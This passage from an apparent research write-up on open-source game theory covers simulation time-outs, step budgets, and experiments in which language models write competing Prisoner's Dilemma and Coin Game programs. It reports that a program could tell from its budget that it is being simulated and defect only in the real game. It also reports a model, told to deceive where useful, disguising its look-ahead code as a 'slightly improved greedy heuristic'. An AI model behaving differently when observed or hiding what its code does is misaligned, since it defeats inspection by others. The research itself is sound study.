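BudgetBot can also time out against an ε-grounded FairBot. How often this happens depends on ε and on the programs' speed. Suppose one second is enough time for 100 of FairBot's random draws. With ε = 0.05, BudgetBot defects in about 0.6% of games, and both players average almost 3. With ε = 0.01, it defects in 37% of games. FairBot runs its own simulation of BudgetBot, which times out about as often, so FairBot defects in about 36% of games. Each player then averages about 2.3.

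A program could combine the two by cooperating immediately with probability ε and otherwise acting as BudgetBot does. With ε = 0.05 and room for 100 runs, two copies would average about 2.99 each. Unlike the ordinary ε-grounded FairBot, the program would halt against an opponent that loops, and would usually defect.

### Giving each simulation a share of the steps

The effect of a time limit in seconds depends on the computer and how it schedules its work. When Mennen tested one timer before the tournament, it took about 18 seconds to stop an endless loop. A simulated program may also start its own timers, which compete with the outer program's timer for the processor.

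A limit on the number of computing steps avoids these problems, because the same program takes the same number of steps on any machine. A comment on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* proposes such a limit, called gas. Each submitted program starts with a fixed number of steps. It can give part of its gas to a simulation, which can give part of its share to a simulation of its own. Every chain of simulations must therefore end.

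The number of runs that fit depends on how much each program passes on. Suppose the budget is a million steps and each run needs 1,000 for its own work:

- If each run passes on half its steps, there is room for about ten runs. With ε = 0.05, about 60% of chains would run out.
- If each run keeps 1,000 steps and passes on the rest, there is room for about 1,000 runs. Practically no chain would run out.

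The budget also limits the branching that occurs when programs simulate several opponents. A program that splits its steps between two simulations can't give them more steps than it has, so the whole tree of simulations fits within the original million steps. But if ε is small, most of these trees would never end on their own, so the budget would cut them short.

Each program therefore still needs a default action for when a simulation runs out of steps. If two plain copiers both cooperate by default, the innermost run cooperates, every earlier run copies it, and the players get 3 each without either program needing random numbers.

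A program may be able to detect from its budget whether it is in a simulation, because it has a million steps in the actual game and fewer in a simulation. A player could therefore exploit the copier with a program that defects when it has the full budget and cooperates when it has less.

Hiding the budget helps only partly, because a program may be able to estimate it by running a task of known length and checking whether the task finishes. The organiser of a contest announced on the same forum in 2011 planned to choose a time limit between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds and keep it secret. A random budget can serve the same purpose as ε if every level of simulation has the same small chance of being the last.

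### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the competing programs in Python. In their main experiments, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 wrote the programs for both players. In each match, the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player's model then read the opponent's program and the results, and wrote a new program for the next match. Each experiment had ten matches, and the researchers ran it ten times. They did the same with the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

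Each program receives its own code, its opponent's current code and the history of the match. The paper does not specify what happens if a program crashes, calls itself forever or takes too long. Its definition of the game, like that of Duclaux and colleagues, assumes that every program returns an action.

The prompts in the paper require the model's function to return "C" or "D" and forbid importing Python modules, but they set no time limit. The closest they come is in a separate experiment, where the prompt calls for "reasonably efficient" analysis of the opponent's code.

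The ban on imports alone does not rule out simulation, because Python's built-in exec function runs code supplied as text. The paper doesn't say whether programs could use it. Two plain copiers that used exec to simulate each other would probably crash before they ran out of time, because Python normally stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls. A rule for errors would then decide their payoffs.

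The paper's one detailed example of simulation comes from the Coin Game, where a model with instructions to deceive its opponent where useful wrote a program that looks one move ahead. The program works as follows:

1. It considers each move it could make.
2. For each one, it predicts the opponent's reply with a rule copied from the opponent's previous program.
3. It works out how many points each move would gain relative to the opponent, and picks the best.

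This program can't regress forever, because it makes a fixed number of predictions and the copied rule doesn't simulate anyone. The program receives the opponent's current code but never uses it, so the predictions may be wrong if the opponent has changed its rule since the last match. The model also planned to disguise the look-ahead as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic", because the opponent would be able to read the code later.

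Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how each program used its opponent's code, and found that this use was highest in the first match and then fell sharply. The models still adapted to each other. From the second match on, a judge model classified only 9.9% of the new strategies as developed independently of the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and mostly settled on versions of tit for tat.

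The language models thus did most of their analysis between matches, when they read programs that had already played. A program that only reacts to the history of the match never has to wait for its opponent's code to finish running. The experiments could therefore produce cooperation without testing how programs that simulate their opponents cope with loops. They also differed from Mennen's game, where the programs met once and had no earlier moves to copy.

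In the separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that compared code without requiring an exact match. The two players' programs were written independently, and the prompt suggested methods such as searching for keywords and counting how often "cooperate" and "defect" appeared. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The programs could also use the match history, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the cooperation came from comparing code.

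Language models can also predict a program's behaviour without running it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and about 84% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones. The models were less accurate on strategies that use random numbers, as the ε-grounded FairBot does.
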